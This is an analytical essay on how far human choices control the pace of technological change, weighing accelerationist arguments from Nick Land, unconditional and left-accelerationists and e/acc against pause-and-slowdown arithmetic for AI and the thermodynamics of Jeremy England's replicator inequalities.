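# How far human choice sets the pace of technological change: accelerationist arguments and the evidence

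## What it means to choose the speed of a technology

People disagree about how far anyone chooses when a technology arrives. One view is that inventors, firms and governments decide what to build and how much effort to put into it. The other is that a technology comes when its ingredients are ready and somebody can profit from it, and that no one's plans make much difference. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give the sharpest recent statement of the second view in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy with artificial intelligence (AI). They reject the comparison of humanity to a ship's captain who sets a course and a speed, and write that it is "more like a roaring stream flowing into a valley". People can put barriers in the water's way, they argue, but it will still reach the valley floor.

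Several schools of thought tend to see technological change as largely outside human control. Accelerationism is a family of views holding that people should intensify technological and capitalist change, or that they cannot restrain it. It grew out of French philosophy of the early 1970s. The British philosopher Nick Land developed it in the 1990s, and the critic Benjamin Noys popularized the name in 2010. Some accelerationists hope to use capitalist technology to get beyond capitalism, while others want more capitalism.

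Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 with a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers. Its followers want technology, especially AI, to develop quickly and without constraints. They see this as the way to solve global problems, and they base their argument on physics and free markets. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats the movement's "blind faith in markets" as more worrying than its faith in technology.

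*Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* (2026), a paper on information retrieval, describes technological determinism, the older, academic idea, as the theory that technology follows an internal logic of efficiency and that society adapts. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) separates a strong form, in which technology dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society can push back but technical momentum still has more influence. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that scholars of science and technology have "conclusively rejected" determinism, by which they mean the doctrine that technology alone shapes society. Someone can reject that doctrine and still think that nobody controls when the next technology comes.

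Accelerationist realism is a more resigned attitude. Its holders expect acceleration to continue whether or not anyone welcomes it, and conclude that the realistic options are to join it, adapt to it or steer it.

### Five kinds of control

"Controlling technology" can mean deciding whether a technology arrives, when it arrives, whether it comes before or after others, what form it takes, or how fast it spreads. Pace covers when it arrives and how fast it spreads.

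Human cloning is the usual example of control over whether a technology is developed. It has been feasible for about a generation, and nobody has developed it. Barnett and colleagues grant that it looks like a genuine counterexample, but reply that a generation is too short a time to tell. Their main concern is the form a technology takes, specifically whether firms should build AI agents that replace workers or tools that assist them. They think competition will lead firms to build the agents.

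In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago sees no reason why tools for cyberattack must come before tools for cyberdefence: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." Drago also gives an example of an invention that did not spread to other uses. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. The historian Alex Roland compares an invention to an open door, an image Jedlička also uses. People make one choice when they invent something and another when they decide whether to use it.

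The five partly overlap. Order depends on when each technology arrives, so if neither of two technologies is a prerequisite for the other, anyone who can delay the earlier one long enough can make the other arrive first. A determinist who accepts that barriers cause delay must therefore also accept some control over order, at least between technologies that would otherwise arrive close together.

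### "Only delaying the inevitable"

The inevitability thesis is the claim that a technology will arrive eventually whatever anyone chooses, but it doesn't specify when. Barnett and colleagues predict that roughly the same technologies will appear in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, but they don't say that the timing will be the same. They write that barriers "will only delay the inevitable" and that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible". They then argue that people ought to speed up automation, and close with a notice that they are hiring software engineers. All of this makes sense only if effort can change when a technology arrives.

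Drago thinks the hiring notice reveals doubt about inevitability, since people who truly believed a technology was inevitable would have no need to work for it. This goes too far, because a person can sensibly work to bring forward something that would have come anyway. But that defence requires accepting that the date depends on what people do, which is the point at issue for pace. Drago is more convincing in calling the inevitability claim unfalsifiable, since its defenders can always describe a missing technology as late, while historians can at least check a claim about dates.

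The word "only" is also questionable, because timing may matter a great deal. Mechanize argues for haste partly on the grounds that automation would bring cures to billions of people alive today, many of whom will be dead if the cures come fifty years later. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that faster progress may be good or bad depending on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. He would therefore put more effort into "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". Mechanize and Ord disagree about how valuable faster progress is, but both assume that its pace can change.

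In politics, people easily confuse the two claims. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, where industry witnesses often presented AI as unavoidable. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, speaking of experts who wanted a pause, said "I don't think it's going to happen". The study attributes his view to a belief in inevitability. But Blumenthal was predicting what people would choose, which leaves open how a pause would affect when the technology arrives.

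Leaders of AI companies have sometimes treated where technology is heading as separate from how fast it gets there. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) criticizes essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic for making advanced AI look like the natural end of history. Yet in the passage it quotes from Amodei's 2024 essay, he writes that humanity was already headed somewhere and that AI offers a chance "to get us there more quickly". By September 2026, Amodei was arguing for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. According to the summary of his argument in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), this could give safety work an extra year or two.

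### Who does the choosing

Humanity doesn't make decisions as a single body, so a claim about control has to be about a particular actor. The smallest such actor is one person. A researcher who resigns changes when a technology arrives only to the extent that nobody else would do the same work. Economists and ethicists call this the question of replaceability. Drago argues that AI talent is so scarce that individuals matter, and mentions a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. The offer shows how much the researcher is worth to one firm competing with others, but it is weak evidence that the researcher affects when the world gets the technology.

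A firm that stops development gives up its lead, and a state that does so may too. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the possibility that very strict American limits on training would push laboratories abroad or make those that stayed irrelevant. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that most frontier AI development happens in the United States, so a short domestic pause could have some effect on its own. The same paper looks to a stable, long-term moratorium to provide the time that solving the hardest safety problems may take.

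For AI, the economist Li Gan uses rough estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. By these estimates, the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), builds similar figures into a model in which a leader who pauses alone has about 12 months before the follower overtakes. The 12 months is largely an input to the model, so it does not independently confirm the estimates. If the figure is right, even a permanent halt by the leader would set the world's frontier back by only about a year, plus whatever time the follower loses by having nobody ahead to copy.

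A joint pause can last as long as the agreement does, but it becomes more fragile over time. In the same model, the time a follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to under six after two years of compliance.

### Measuring the difference a choice makes

Agency over pace is how much a deliberate choice changes the date a technology arrives. If a capability would arrive at T₀ without the choice and at T₁ with it, the measure is T₁ − T₀. Gan counts delay this way, as the number of months later a milestone arrives than it would at full speed.

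Whether a choice sped up or slowed down a technology depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Comparing with the past is a poor substitute, because a technology may advance faster this year than last and still be behind where it would have been without some law. Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that even declining to pursue something that would have sped up progress can count as a slowdown. The effect of a choice also depends on what other people would have done. Farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks its first inventors probably made it arrive earlier but did not permanently raise the speed of history.

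Suppose that a capability requires ten doublings of performance, roughly a thousandfold improvement, and that performance doubles every year. The capability arrives in 10 years. A six-month pause, after which work resumes at the old rate, delays it to 10.5 years. The delay is shorter if inputs accumulate during the pause and let developers make up some of the lost time. Lengthening the doubling time to 18 months instead delays the capability to 15 years.

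| Choice made now | Arrival if 10 doublings away | Arrival if 20 doublings away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 20 years |
| Six-month pause, no catching up | 10.5 years | 20.5 years |
| Six-month pause, half the lost time recovered | 10.25 years | 20.25 years |
| 18-month doubling time for three years, then 12 months again | 11 years | 21 years |
| 18-month doubling time throughout | 15 years | 30 years |

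A pause delays a technology by the same amount however distant the goal is, but a lasting slowdown causes a longer delay the further there is to go. Ord draws the same distinction for the whole course of history, where a delay shifts the curve to the right and a slowdown stretches it. A temporary slowdown has the same eventual effect as a pause. For example, three years at two-thirds of the normal rate delays later progress by one year.

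The same arithmetic applies to AI forecasts. The evaluation group METR measures an AI agent's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that if horizons had been half as long as measured, AI would reach month-long tasks only 0.6 years later, the time one doubling takes. If horizons took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years.

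*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in spending on computing power, or compute, could lengthen the horizon's doubling time. In the paper's model, the horizon depends on the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and efficiency improves with the compute that laboratories use for experiments. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that one growth rate is a fixed multiple of the other, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon.

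They then use OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. The projected date for AI to complete month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability moves from 2029 to 2033, and the date for 80 percent reliability is seven years later than the simple trend implies. The data stop in 2025, so the estimated delays are more useful than the dates. The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, is the bottleneck. If AI systems learn to speed up AI research without more chips, slower compute growth will delay progress less than the model predicts.

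How much a pause delays a technology depends on what accumulates during the pause. AI Impacts describes two extremes. In one, underlying progress continues during the pause and laboratories quickly catch up to it afterwards. In the other, laboratories resume at the old rate, so the delay equals the full length of the pause. The actual delay falls somewhere between, and a complete recovery is less likely because, among other things, paused laboratories miss out on experience, revenue and better research tools.

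Gan models compute, an input that does accumulate. If compute doubles every six months and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, Gan's equations imply that a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month run delays the first new milestone by the full 12 months but the last by only about five. The effect of a pause can thus shrink for later milestones, whereas the effect of a slower growth rate builds up. An estimate of how much people can control the pace is therefore of little use unless it specifies the capability.

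### What might set the pace

Accelerationists and their critics have proposed six main mechanisms that drive the pace or limit anyone's power to change it:

- Capital reinforces itself: profits pay for machines and machines raise profits, with nobody in charge of the loop.
- Thermodynamics favours systems that capture and use more energy, and technological civilization is one of them.
- Prices and expected returns determine how much research effort goes into a problem.
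- Inventions have prerequisites, which fix much of their order, and somebody soon takes each step that becomes possible.
- Rivals carry on when one actor stops.
- People who expect a technology to come soon invest and plan as though it will, and so help to bring it about.

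## Capitalism as a process that drives itself

The philosopher Nick Land holds that capitalism drives itself, and that people take part in it without controlling it. In the 1990s he and the theorist Sadie Plant were the central figures in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) at Warwick University. e-flux's *Notes on Blacceleration* describes the group as a "cult of personality". Its members mixed French philosophy with science fiction, rave music and cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. They coined "hyperstition", a word for fictions that help make themselves true. Land later became a leading writer of neoreaction, an online movement hostile to democracy, but his theory of acceleration predates those politics and doesn't depend on them.

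### Commerce and industry in a loop

Land gives his plainest account of the mechanism in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. He starts with negative feedback, in which a device corrects any drift from a set state. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms. A steam engine's governor closes the valve when the engine runs too fast. In positive feedback, a change produces more change in the same direction. When a microphone stands too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up its own amplified sound, and the noise builds to a howl.

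In Land's view, modern economies contain a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other". The blogger Edmund Berger explains some of the steps in this loop in *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), published on the site Synthetic Zero. He begins with Marx's formula M–C–M′, in which a capitalist turns money (M) into a commodity (C), sells it for more money (M′), and starts again with the larger sum. Better machines lower prices, lower prices bring in more buyers, and the larger market pays for still better machines.

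In *Teleoplexy*, Land defines acceleration as "the time-structure of capital accumulation". He borrows from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk the idea that production grows by becoming more roundabout. Someone who stops catching fish by hand in order to make a net eats less today but catches more later. Saving and toolmaking are then parts of one activity, so Land refuses to separate technology from the economy. Writers in this tradition call the combination technocapital.

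Finally, Land argues that the loop becomes more autonomous as it closes, meaning that it produces more of its own inputs, as when factories make the machines for other factories. He describes a process that grows only in order to grow, with humanity as its "temporary host, not its master". His 1994 essay "Meltdown" imagined the end point, which Oscar Tyler describes in *The Future Takes Care of Itself* (2026) as a "technocapital singularity", where markets, machinery and intelligence are so tightly integrated that capitalism seems to run as an inhuman circuit.

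Reinvested profits compound, and few of Land's critics deny it. But a self-reinforcing process can still be controlled, because its growth depends on the rate of return. Suppose a firm earns 20 percent a year and reinvests all of it. Its capital doubles in just under four years and grows about 38-fold in twenty. If a tax takes half the profit, the capital takes more than seven years to double and grows less than sevenfold in twenty. Compounding makes the outcome more sensitive to a lasting change in the rate, so positive feedback by itself gives governments more influence over the pace. Land therefore has to show that nobody can change the rate, or that those who try will fail. He argues that capitalism breaks up the institutions that might restrain it, and separately that it leaves them too little time to act.

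### Deterritorialization and its opposite

Land calls this breaking up "deterritorialization", a term he takes from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) by the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Xenogothic's *Descent into the Maelstrom* (2024), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a territory as "a bordered ground" on which various processes come into play. The ground can be a piece of land, a trade, a family role, a set of customs or anything else that keeps people and things in their places. Deterritorialization pulls them loose, as when a peasant who leaves the village for a factory gives up a plot, a set of duties and a standing among neighbours, and now has labour to sell to whoever will pay. Land equates territory with negative feedback and deterritorialization with escape from that feedback. He calls deterritorialization "the only thing accelerationism has ever really talked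 about".

Accelerationists often cite a passage of *Anti-Oedipus* in which Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary. They consider withdrawing from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised poor countries to do, and then wonder whether to go further into it and "accelerate the process". The critic Steven Shaviro argues in *No Speed Limit* that readers have taken these lines out of context, because Deleuze and Guattari were answering Amin's advice and meant the lines partly as a provocation.

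Shaviro's more serious charge is that Land ignores half of the theory. Deleuze and Guattari describe a "twofold movement", in which capitalism loosens old arrangements and also imposes new limits through a "violent and artificial reterritorialization". For example, a company may upset an entire industry with an invention and then use patents to stop anybody else from building on it. Mark Fisher, a critic who had belonged to the CCRU, concluded in his essay "Postcapitalist Desire" that accelerating the process means accelerating the forces of release that capitalism obstructs, not "accelerating any or everything in capitalism willy-nilly".

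These limits do not necessarily weaken capitalism. Deleuze and Guattari, quoted in Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast*, write that social systems make a habit of "feeding on the contradictions they give rise to". Shaviro's example is the 2008 financial crisis, when the US government rescued the big banks and let them resume the practices that had caused the collapse. On this reading, capitalism survives by alternately loosening and tightening, which fits poorly with Land's picture of a runaway process.

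Land himself has conceded that something slows capitalism down. In *Re-accelerationism*, an earlier blog post, he writes that acceleration is "historically compensated", meaning that a decelerator alongside industrial capitalism gradually drains its momentum. He blames what neoreactionaries call the Cathedral, meaning progressive institutions such as universities and the press. He made a similar point in his early book on the writer Georges Bataille, which roselyddon quotes in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*. Land says there that political intervention has always restrained competition, so that capitalism has never existed "as an achieved system". In "Teleoplexy" he finds it conceivable that a state, a company or a research institution could abort the singularity, perhaps in the name of "friendly AI".

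Land and Shaviro both think something restrains technological change, though they disagree about what it is and whether to welcome it. Land's complaint that progressive politics has held technology back implies that institutions affect when technologies arrive. Runaway growth is then something he hopes for, and in "Re-accelerationism" he calls it a "guiding objective". Their agreement doesn't show how strong the restraints are, since neither writer tries to measure them, and restraints that have held so far may still fail.

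### Too little time to decide

Land's argument about time would apply even if every institution stayed intact. He writes that the time for making decisions is "undergoing systematic compression". The faster things change, the less time people have to think, though they tend to assume they will always have as much as before. He suspects that if a public conversation about acceleration is now beginning, it is "just in time to be too late".

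The conclusion follows only with some help from premises that Land leaves unstated. Laid out in full, the argument needs four:

1. Collective decisions take time.
2. The time before events settle a matter is getting shorter.
3. Institutions cannot speed up their decisions to match.
4. Institutions cannot make the necessary decisions in advance.

Whether lawmakers have less and less time to make decisions depends on the technology. If a technology improves at a steady percentage rate, each doubling takes equally long, so lawmakers have the same time to respond to each one. They have less time only when the rate rises. Tyler thinks Land has noticed something real, since algorithmic trading and machine learning run much faster than politics. Other fields have slowed. The theorist Alex Williams, writing in e-flux in 2013, pointed out that the American and Soviet space programmes collapsed from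 the 1970s under political pressure and budget cuts. He also complained that technology now offered little beyond "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". That complaint counts against a general acceleration in the decades before 2013, but it predates the recent advances in AI and so is little evidence about AI today.

Rough figures show how much lawmakers would have to speed up. If a legislature takes three years to pass and apply a rule, and the technology doubles in capability every year, the technology will be eight times as capable when the rule takes effect. If the doubling time falls to six months, it will be 64 times as capable, and lawmakers would have to finish in 18 months to be no further behind than before. They can sometimes move much faster. In 2008 the US Congress authorized the bank rescue within three weeks of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. But Shaviro complained that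 the rescue restored the old system and prepared the way for the next crisis. Officials in a hurry are likely to choose whatever protects existing arrangements, and some steps, such as consulting the people a law will affect, are hard to do well quickly.

The premise about deciding in advance is the weakest, and Land's own example counts against it. An engineer who fits a governor to a steam engine decides once how the valve will respond to each speed, so nobody has to deliberate while the engine is racing. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, a rule they set long before any particular crash. Legislators can likewise create a duty that takes effect when a technology reaches a threshold it has not yet reached.

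Such rules require people to know what to measure. Shaviro, following the economist John Maynard Keynes, stresses that some future events have no calculable probability, and a rule written for a foreseen danger may do nothing about an unforeseen one. A rule that stops work until someone has looked into a surprise requires less foresight, but someone still has to notice the surprise.

Land's argument is also circular. Decision-makers who can slow a technology gain time for their next decision. Land can rule this out only by assuming that they can't slow it, which is what the shortage of time was supposed to prove. He does show that each postponed decision may have to deal with a larger change in less time. That is a good reason to decide early, and his essay opens by telling anyone who is trying to make up their mind about accelerationism that they had better do so quickly.

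### Unconditional accelerationism

Around 2017 a group of bloggers took Land's doubts about human control further. They called their position unconditional accelerationism because it attached no left-wing or right-wing conditions to the process. Berger argues that collective management of technological and economic change becomes impossible "in the long-run". Vincent Garton, another of the group, wrote that "the world will route around our decisions", so people might as well do whatever they think good or interesting. In their view, neither pushing the process nor resisting it would alter it as a whole.

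They called this attitude anti-praxis, where praxis means putting a theory into practice. Many readers took it as advice to do nothing. Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020) rejects that reading. Berger rejects it too, objecting to collective attempts to steer the process but leaving room for individuals to act.

Berger argues that planners need to see and classify whatever they plan, and that society is becoming too complex for anyone to do so. His most precise evidence comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who built devices called homeostats that kept changing their settings until they reached a stable state together. Berger quotes the historian of science Andrew Pickering, who says that four fully interconnected homeostats with 25 possible states each could settle within a couple of seconds, but a hundred would take vastly longer than the age of the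 universe. This is because four units have 25⁴, or about 390,000, joint states, while a hundred have 25¹⁰⁰, a number with 140 digits.

The calculation assumes that every unit is connected to every other. If the same hundred units were split into 25 separate groups of four, each group would settle in a couple of seconds, and all of them could do so at once. Real institutions, such as towns, ministries and companies, lie between these extremes. They affect one another, but most of what each does not affect most of the others. Berger insists that modular and decentralized planning will fail too, but he offers no comparable calculation for them. Slowing a single technology also does not require a whole society to reach equilibrium, and may require agreement only among the few actors able to build it.

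Berger also expects growing complexity to make size a liability and shift control to smaller firms and finally to individuals. So far, the opposite has happened on the internet. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, points to the domination of online life by companies such as Google, Amazon and Netflix. Shaviro adds that large companies plan centrally on a massive scale to manage supply, demand and profit.

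Berger writes that to regain control, governments would have to restrict the movement of people, goods and money, obstruct new technology, and limit what people can do with tools. He regards this as a terrible sacrifice and writes that the scenario "does not seem very likely". Like Senator Blumenthal's remark about a pause in AI, that is a forecast about what people will be willing to do, and it doesn't show that they couldn't do it. His argument also concerns the long run, and a restriction that eventually collapses may still delay a technology for decades. Even though all human arrangements end, people still have to decide what to do with them in the meantime. One reader made a similar objection beneath the post, calling Berger's argument "an ontological claim masquerading as practical concern".

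Another difficulty with the idea that pushing is pointless is that Berger recommends agorism (trading outside the reach of the state) and "exit" from existing institutions as ways of "furthering the process". If individuals can further it, their actions make some difference to its pace.

### Planning and the meaning of "capital"

Left-accelerationists share Land's enthusiasm for technology but reject his confidence in capitalism. Williams and the political theorist Nick Srnicek set out this position in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. Under capitalism, they say, people may move fast, but only within limits that never change, because every innovation has to yield a profit. They describe acceleration in their sense as "navigational", meaning that people explore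 what is possible and choose where to go. In his e-flux essay, Williams writes that Land wants capital to be free from human interference, while he himself wants people to be free to govern themselves by rules they have reasons to accept.

They also think that capitalism holds technology back, citing patent wars, corporate monopolies over ideas, and constant new versions of the same consumer products. Their remedy is to take over the existing systems of production, finance and logistics and put them to common use, using economic modelling and data analysis. They admire Project Cybersyn, an attempt in Chile in the early 1970s to manage state industry through a computer network, and similar Soviet work of the 1950s and 1960s. They acknowledge that both failed, and blame the political and technological constraints of the time. They expect to estimate the likely range of outcomes and adjust along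 the way, rather than control the economy exactly.

Cunningham (2015), in *A Marxist heresy?*, objects that "speeding up" technology differs from "steering" it. He observes that when Williams and Srnicek turn to what should be done, their key word becomes "repurposing" rather than acceleration. A government could repurpose a retailer's delivery network without speeding up any invention. Most of the manifesto is therefore about the form and use of technology. It also claims that technology would advance faster without capitalism's restrictions, but two abandoned planning projects are weak evidence for this.

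Shaviro is sympathetic to the manifesto and agrees that people can turn technologies to uses their makers never intended. For the same reason, he distrusts its call for "maximal mastery" over society and its environment. He also doubts the economist Friedrich Hayek's claim that market prices gather knowledge no planner could possess, because prices cannot carry information about a future that nobody can estimate. Shaviro concludes that planning never works as well as planners wish but is not as futile as Hayek claims. This leaves room for some control over pace, since a government can delay or hasten one technology by several years without mastering anything else.

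Land replies that left-accelerationists have invented an artificial distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration. Capital, he writes, "is nothing beside the abstract accelerative social factor". He argues that anything that consistently feeds acceleration will "necessarily, or by essence, be capital", so he confidently dismisses the prospect of left-accelerationism gaining serious momentum.

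As it stands, Land's claim that only capital accelerates is true by definition. If a publicly owned laboratory, working to a government plan, doubled the rate of progress in computer chips, it would count as capital under his definition. He would still be right, but Williams and Srnicek would have what they wanted. If he instead means capital in the ordinary sense, privately owned and invested for profit, the laboratory would be a counterexample, and he would need evidence that no such laboratory could succeed. Böhm-Bawerk's idea of roundabout production doesn't supply that evidence, because a state that makes its citizens consume less in order to build steelworks is accumulating capital in Böhm-Bawerk's sense, whoever owns the steelworks.

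Land could support his position by arguing that competition favours the organizations that reinvest the most, so any institution able to keep accelerating will come to behave like a capitalist firm, whatever its founders intended. This is a historical claim, and comparing public and private efforts to develop the same technology could test it. Land makes no such comparison in his reply to the left-accelerationists.

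In his 2025 essay, Noys makes the broader complaint that both camps turn technology "from a social reality into a mythic force", and that the question of who controls it threatens to disappear. An essay in the magazine Fillip applies an earlier version of his criticism to Marx's description of machinery as a power that moves itself. Talk of self-moving technology leaves out the energy machines use, which usually comes from finite resources. Tyler similarly argues that Land inflates a historical tendency into a principle of reality, which pushes labour, law and class conflict into the background. These omissions matter for pace because Land's loop runs through wages, property law and power supplies, and at each of these points somebody can raise a cost, withhold permission or offer a subsidy.

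Noys describes followers of effective accelerationism as borrowing from Land and from science fiction. In calling for deregulation, they assume that regulation slows technology down.

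## The thermodynamic argument of effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationists share Land's expectation of a technocapital singularity, but they base it on physics, arguing that nature favours civilizations that capture and use more energy. Writing as Beff Jezos, the physicist Guillaume Verdon made this case in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points posted on Substack. Verdon had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded Extropic, which designs chips that compute with thermal noise. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023. In an interview that month with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he defended the movement under his own name and discussed the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much power they use.

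Set out as numbered steps, Verdon's argument runs as follows:

1. When an outside source of energy keeps driving a collection of matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy able to do work) and turns it into entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Verdon takes this idea, dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England.
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does this better.
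3. Life arose in this way. Evolution is a special case of the same process, because organisms that make more copies of themselves use up more free energy.
4. Intelligence is a faster form of adaptation, since it lets organisms recognize patterns that lead them to resources.
5. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" made up of many people. Capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilization, so it is a form of intelligence too.
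6. The likelier future is therefore one with larger and smarter civilizations that find more energy and use it on a grander scale.
7. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help to speed it up.

Verdon also argues that markets adapt better than central planners do, a claim that can stand or fall without the physics.

### England's inequality

The laws of mechanics work equally well in either direction of time, so a film of colliding molecules would show nothing impossible if it ran backwards. Heat makes one direction likelier. When a sequence of molecular events releases heat into its surroundings, it is likelier than its exact reverse by a factor that grows exponentially with the heat. The physicist Gavin Crooks derived a general form of this rule in 1999, and Verdon cites it. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended the rule from single sequences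 to changes that an observer can see, such as one bacterium becoming two:

β⟨ΔQ⟩ + ΔS_int ≥ ln [ π(I→II) / π(II→I) ]

- I and II are the starting and finishing conditions, for example a dish with one bacterium and the same dish with two.
- π(I→II) is the probability that the system goes from I to II in a given time, and π(II→I) is the probability that it goes back in an equal time.
- ⟨ΔQ⟩ is the average heat that the change releases into the surroundings.
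- β is 1/k_BT, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying the heat by β gives the entropy that the surroundings gain.
- ΔS_int is the change in the entropy of the system itself.

The left-hand side is the total entropy that the change produces. Under the ordinary second law of thermodynamics, this total cannot be negative on average. England's version is stricter, because a change that is harder to reverse must produce more entropy. If a change is a million times more likely than its reverse, it must produce at least ln 1,000,000 (about 13.8) units of entropy.

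England then applied the inequality to a replicator, meaning anything that copies itself. Let g be the rate at which each replicator makes copies and δ the rate at which a new copy turns back into the ingredients it came from. In a short time dt, the chance of a copy is g dt and the chance of a reversal is δ dt, so the inequality becomes

βΔq + Δs_int ≥ ln (g/δ)

where Δq and Δs_int are the heat and the internal entropy change for one copy. England also solved this for the fastest possible net growth:

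g_max − δ = δ (e^(βΔq + Δs_int) − 1)

If two replicators have the same δ and the same Δs_int, the one that releases more heat can grow faster. This is the closest the 2013 paper comes to Verdon's claim. England's general inequality has held up well. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives it by a different method and concludes that it rests on "serious physical ideas".

### A limit on a ratio, not on a speed

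The time dt appears in both probabilities and cancels, so the formula limits how much faster copying can be than reversal, but not how fast either happens. A molecule that copies itself twice an hour and reverts once an hour has the same ratio, 2, as one that copies itself twice a century and reverts once a century. Both must produce at least ln 2 (about 0.7) units of entropy per copy. England himself notes that g − δ can be arbitrarily large while the minimum entropy produced per copy stays the same.

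England's examples also show a trade-off between how fast a replicator grows and how long it lasts. For a self-replicating RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years, he calculates that copying must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA is far more durable, so copying it at the same speed by the same reaction would need 16, more than the reaction can supply. England observes that one way for a replicator to outcompete similar ones is to be simpler and less durable. This fits poorly with the theory that physics favours ever greater civilizations.

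The bacterium *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum heat that England estimates for it. He adds that the inequality might allow it to grow dramatically faster on the same heat. The speed of the slowest chemical reactions it depends on probably limits its growth far more than the inequality does.

Thermodynamics describes the direction in which a reaction tends to go, but not its speed, which chemists study as kinetics. At room temperature and pressure, graphite is thermodynamically more stable than diamond, yet diamonds last for geological ages because their atoms would have to cross a high energy barrier to become graphite. A catalyst lowers such a barrier and speeds up a reaction without changing its direction. If the comparison with society holds at all, research budgets act like catalysts, and export controls and safety rules act like barriers. Someone could therefore accept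 all of Verdon's physics and still think that people control the pace of technological change.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, goes further and argues that the replicator formula doesn't limit these rates at all, although the general inequality stands. England's δ describes a copy that turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. If that happened at a steady rate per individual, the laws of thermodynamics would also require new replicators to form spontaneously at least as fast as they form by copying, so they would hardly count as replicators. Real replicators decay in other ways. Bacteria die, and RNA reacts with water and breaks into different products. Copying and decay are then separate processes, and no general law connects their rates.

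Kolchinsky shows that the formula gives a very low minimum for entropy production if δ stands for ordinary death. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* die in each generation, which implies a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. England estimates that a dividing cell actually produces about 330 billion units.

### Permitting dissipation and selecting for it

England's 2013 inequality gives the minimum dissipation, or energy released as heat, for a given change. It doesn't determine which changes will happen. The idea that matter drifts towards higher dissipation comes from later work.

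Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked whether a driven system that starts in state I is more likely to end up in II or in III. In slightly simplified notation, their answer is

ln [ π(I→II) / π(I→III) ] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ means the value for II minus the value for III.

- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as a given outcome, which is larger for disordered ones.
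- R is the probability of returning from that outcome to I in the same time, with the driving force run backwards. Low energy barriers make it high.
- Ψ is the average heat released on the way, in units of k_BT.
- Φ is a correction for how much the heat varies from one path to another.

Verdon's second step keeps Ψ and drops the other terms, but more heat favours an outcome only when those terms are equal. One of them, R, depends on kinetics. Perunov and colleagues state that the outcome with the highest average dissipation is not necessarily a likely one, because variation in the heat can cancel the advantage. They also concede that calculating R requires knowing the rate of every possible transition, and that anyone who knew those rates might as well simulate the whole system. They avoid this problem by comparing outcomes that are equally disordered and equally easy to reach, and they expect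 the likely ones among these to have a history of reliably high dissipation.

Their simplest example is a particle that can hop left or right. The driving force regularly lowers the barrier on the left, so the particle usually hops that way. A typical hop to the left releases heat, while a hop to the right releases none. In this example, the more likely hop is also the one that releases heat because the three physicists deliberately set up the driving force so that the particle could return equally easily from either side.

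A system can dissipate a lot of energy and still end up in a state that dissipates little. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) simulated 20 particles that randomly formed and broke springlike bonds while an outside force shook one of them at a steady frequency. When they made stretched bonds less likely to break, networks in tune with the shaking lasted longer, and the system came to absorb more energy than randomly connected networks would. When they made stretched bonds more likely to break, the networks in tune with the shaking broke apart, and what was left absorbed less energy than random networks. They describe the remains as "shattered" but still count the result as dissipative adaptation. Because the theory covers both results, it gives no reason to expect a civilization to grow rather than collapse.

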